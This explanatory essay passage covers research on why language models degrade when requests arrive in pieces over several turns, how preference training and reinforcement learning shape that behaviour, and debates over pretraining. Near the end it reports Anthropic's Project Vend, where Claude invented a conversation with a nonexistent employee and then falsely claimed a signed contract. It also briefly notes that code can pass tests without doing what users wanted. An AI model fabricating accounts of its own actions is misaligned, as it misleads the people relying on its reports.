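Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when the user supplies missing details without being asked. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one complete instruction, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, at most one piece at a time.

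Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, average performance fell by 39 per cent. The researchers also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a list, and performance stayed at 95 per cent of the original level. The wording of the pieces therefore explains little of the drop. For two models, the researchers also tested ways of repeating the information:

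| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a summary of them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both models did worse with the earlier conversation than without it, even when the last message contained everything, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess the missing details, propose a complete answer too early and then rely on it. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The models' best runs were only 16 per cent worse on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

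The user in these conversations was another language model, which provided the remaining details however the tested model responded. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users may never supply some details. Real users don't usually reveal a request piece by piece, but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into two messages was enough to make the results unreliable.

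Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. Early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested recent models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues reported a similar comparison in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieving documents improved answers, but that performance still dropped when the question was spread over several turns.

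In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score also fell, from 75.2 on a patient's opening question to 59.0 on the follow-ups. This is weaker evidence than Laban and colleagues' result, because they held the task constant, whereas follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 per cent of the failures but turned 15 per cent of the successes into failures. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked just as well in a smaller sample, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the conversation.

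The rescued failures fit Ortega and colleagues' account, in which a model treats its own guess as something it has learned. But programming scores fell by 0.133 without the earlier replies, perhaps because those replies contained useful work. Some of the rescues may also be due to luck, since repeating a selected edit three times gave the same kind of result in only 43 of 60 cases.

In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters to handle arithmetic problems given in pieces. They first used examples to train the models to wait, or to ask for a specific missing detail, before answering. They then trained each model to give each word of an answer the same probability at the end of a conversation as it did when shown the whole problem at once. This closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap between the two settings.

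No stronger model supplied the answers, so the small models could already solve these problems. They hadn't learned how to behave while information was still missing. However, the researchers wrote the missing details into the training problems, and learning to wait for a number is easier than learning to notice that a grieving customer hasn't mentioned why she is cancelling an order.

### What ratings and rewards supply

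Developers add two main kinds of information after pretraining, and both come from outside the original text. One is human judgment. As The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) explains, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. If r is the score of a reply, a common formula for the raters' choices is

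P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from the text it would have written before. With that penalty, the best possible result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty.

Suppose someone writes "Book me a table for Friday", and 10 per cent of the time the model asks how many people are coming, but otherwise it invents a number. If raters prefer the complete-looking booking 73 per cent of the time, the difference in scores is 1. With β at 1, training lowers the probability of the question from 10 to 4 per cent. If raters had instead preferred the question 73 per cent of the time, its probability would have risen to 23 per cent. This is one way training on preferences could produce the decline in clarifying questions that Shaikh and colleagues found.

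Ratings record a judgment of whether a reply suited a request, which ordinary text rarely does. But the rater is often not the person who made the request. She sees the same words as the model and has to guess what the writer wanted, so her rating teaches the model what people usually mean by such words. A rating from the person who made the request could have revealed what he meant.

The other kind of information comes from tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that have to pass tests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The model now gets information about the effects of its own actions, as in Douglas and colleagues' card game. But code can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

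Both methods depend heavily on pretraining. In the formula for ratings, a reply that had zero probability before training still has zero afterwards. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. A network that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, whereas a base model might produce it once in 50.

Post-training can still improve a model greatly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Post-training can also reduce performance. The New Atlantis notes that GPT-4's score on an economics exam fell from 90 to 77 per cent after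 training on human ratings, although its average across many tests hardly changed.

Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement is new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested models with many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given many attempts. A model that is right 2 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so training may largely have made rare successes common. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, found that longer training enabled a model to solve some problems that its base model had never solved. Both kinds of improvement help a user who gets one answer, but only the *ProRL* result shows that training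 taught the model something it could not already do.

### Scaffold or dead end

In 2022, Andreas expected models to learn from text first and from interaction later. Human caretakers spend years talking with a child, and he thought that repeating this with machines would be far too slow for research. If pretraining supplied even an approximate model of how beliefs, desires and intentions lead to utterances, interactive training could build on it and be efficient. Developers have largely followed that order. However, they generally write an agent's goals into the prompt and reward the model for achieving them, rather than translating the goals into the model's internal representation of intentions, as he suggested.

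In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems will soon learn mainly from experience they gain through interaction, because human data is running short in important fields and doesn't contain discoveries that people have yet to make. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, which a program could check. They also want rewards to come from consequences, such as a person's report that a cake tasted good, instead of an expert's opinion of the recipe.

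Sutton went further in an interview with Patel that September, arguing that language models learn to imitate people and have no goal in the world against which to check what they have learned. He concluded that pretraining isn't a sound basis for learning from experience. Patel thought imitation could be a useful starting point. The success of reinforcement learning on pretrained models supports Patel's view, though it doesn't show that pretraining is the best starting point or that later systems will still need it.

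LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in *AI And The Limits Of Language* (2022) that most human knowledge isn't linguistic, and that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. In a podcast that year, LeCun gave the example of an object that moves with the table it sits on when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

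Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled this sort of physical reasoning easily a year later. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its success isn't a clean test of learning from text alone, although still images don't show a table moving either. The failed example is evidence against LeCun's judgment of what text leaves out, but weaker evidence against his wider claim, which also concerns planning and skilled movement.

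Aschenbrenner expects large-scale pretraining to provide most of the ability models need. He argued that base models already had great raw ability, and that developers were releasing it by adding human feedback, tools and time to reason. He thought it plausible that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Sutskever's early claim that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it supports a similar view. Yue and colleagues' results also fit this view, since reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities the base models already had. AlphaProof, however, fits Silver and Sutton's view.

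Neither example transfers easily to understanding people. A computer can check 100 million proofs without human involvement, but only the writer can confirm what she meant by a message. Popular assistants have enormous numbers of conversations, and users sometimes correct them. More often, though, a disappointed user rewords the request or gives up, and the developer has to infer what went wrong from more text.

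### What agents can and cannot settle

An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages, and see the results. Today's agents don't settle the forecasting dispute, because developers typically train them with text, images, ratings and rewards together, and an agent's success doesn't show which of these was responsible.

Agents can get some of the missing context at the time of use. If a user writes "Move it to Thursday", a model can't learn from pretraining what "it" is, but an agent with access to the calendar can look it up. In Cheng and Cotterell's terms, the calendar turns some of the situation outside the text into text that the model can read. A text-only model could also use the calendar if somebody pasted it into the prompt, so this advantage comes more from access to the situation than from training on images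 or rewards.

A model that can act and converse can still make errors that come from imitating people in a different position. In 2025, Anthropic described *Project Vend*, an experiment in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Claude invented a conversation about restocking with an employee who didn't exist. When somebody pointed this out, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, and it later offered to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. A human shopkeeper who mentions a conversation has usually had it, so a model that imitates shopkeepers could mention one that never happened and then treat it as fact.

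An agent that can send messages can ask a user what they meant, unlike someone reading old letters, but it must first notice that something is missing.
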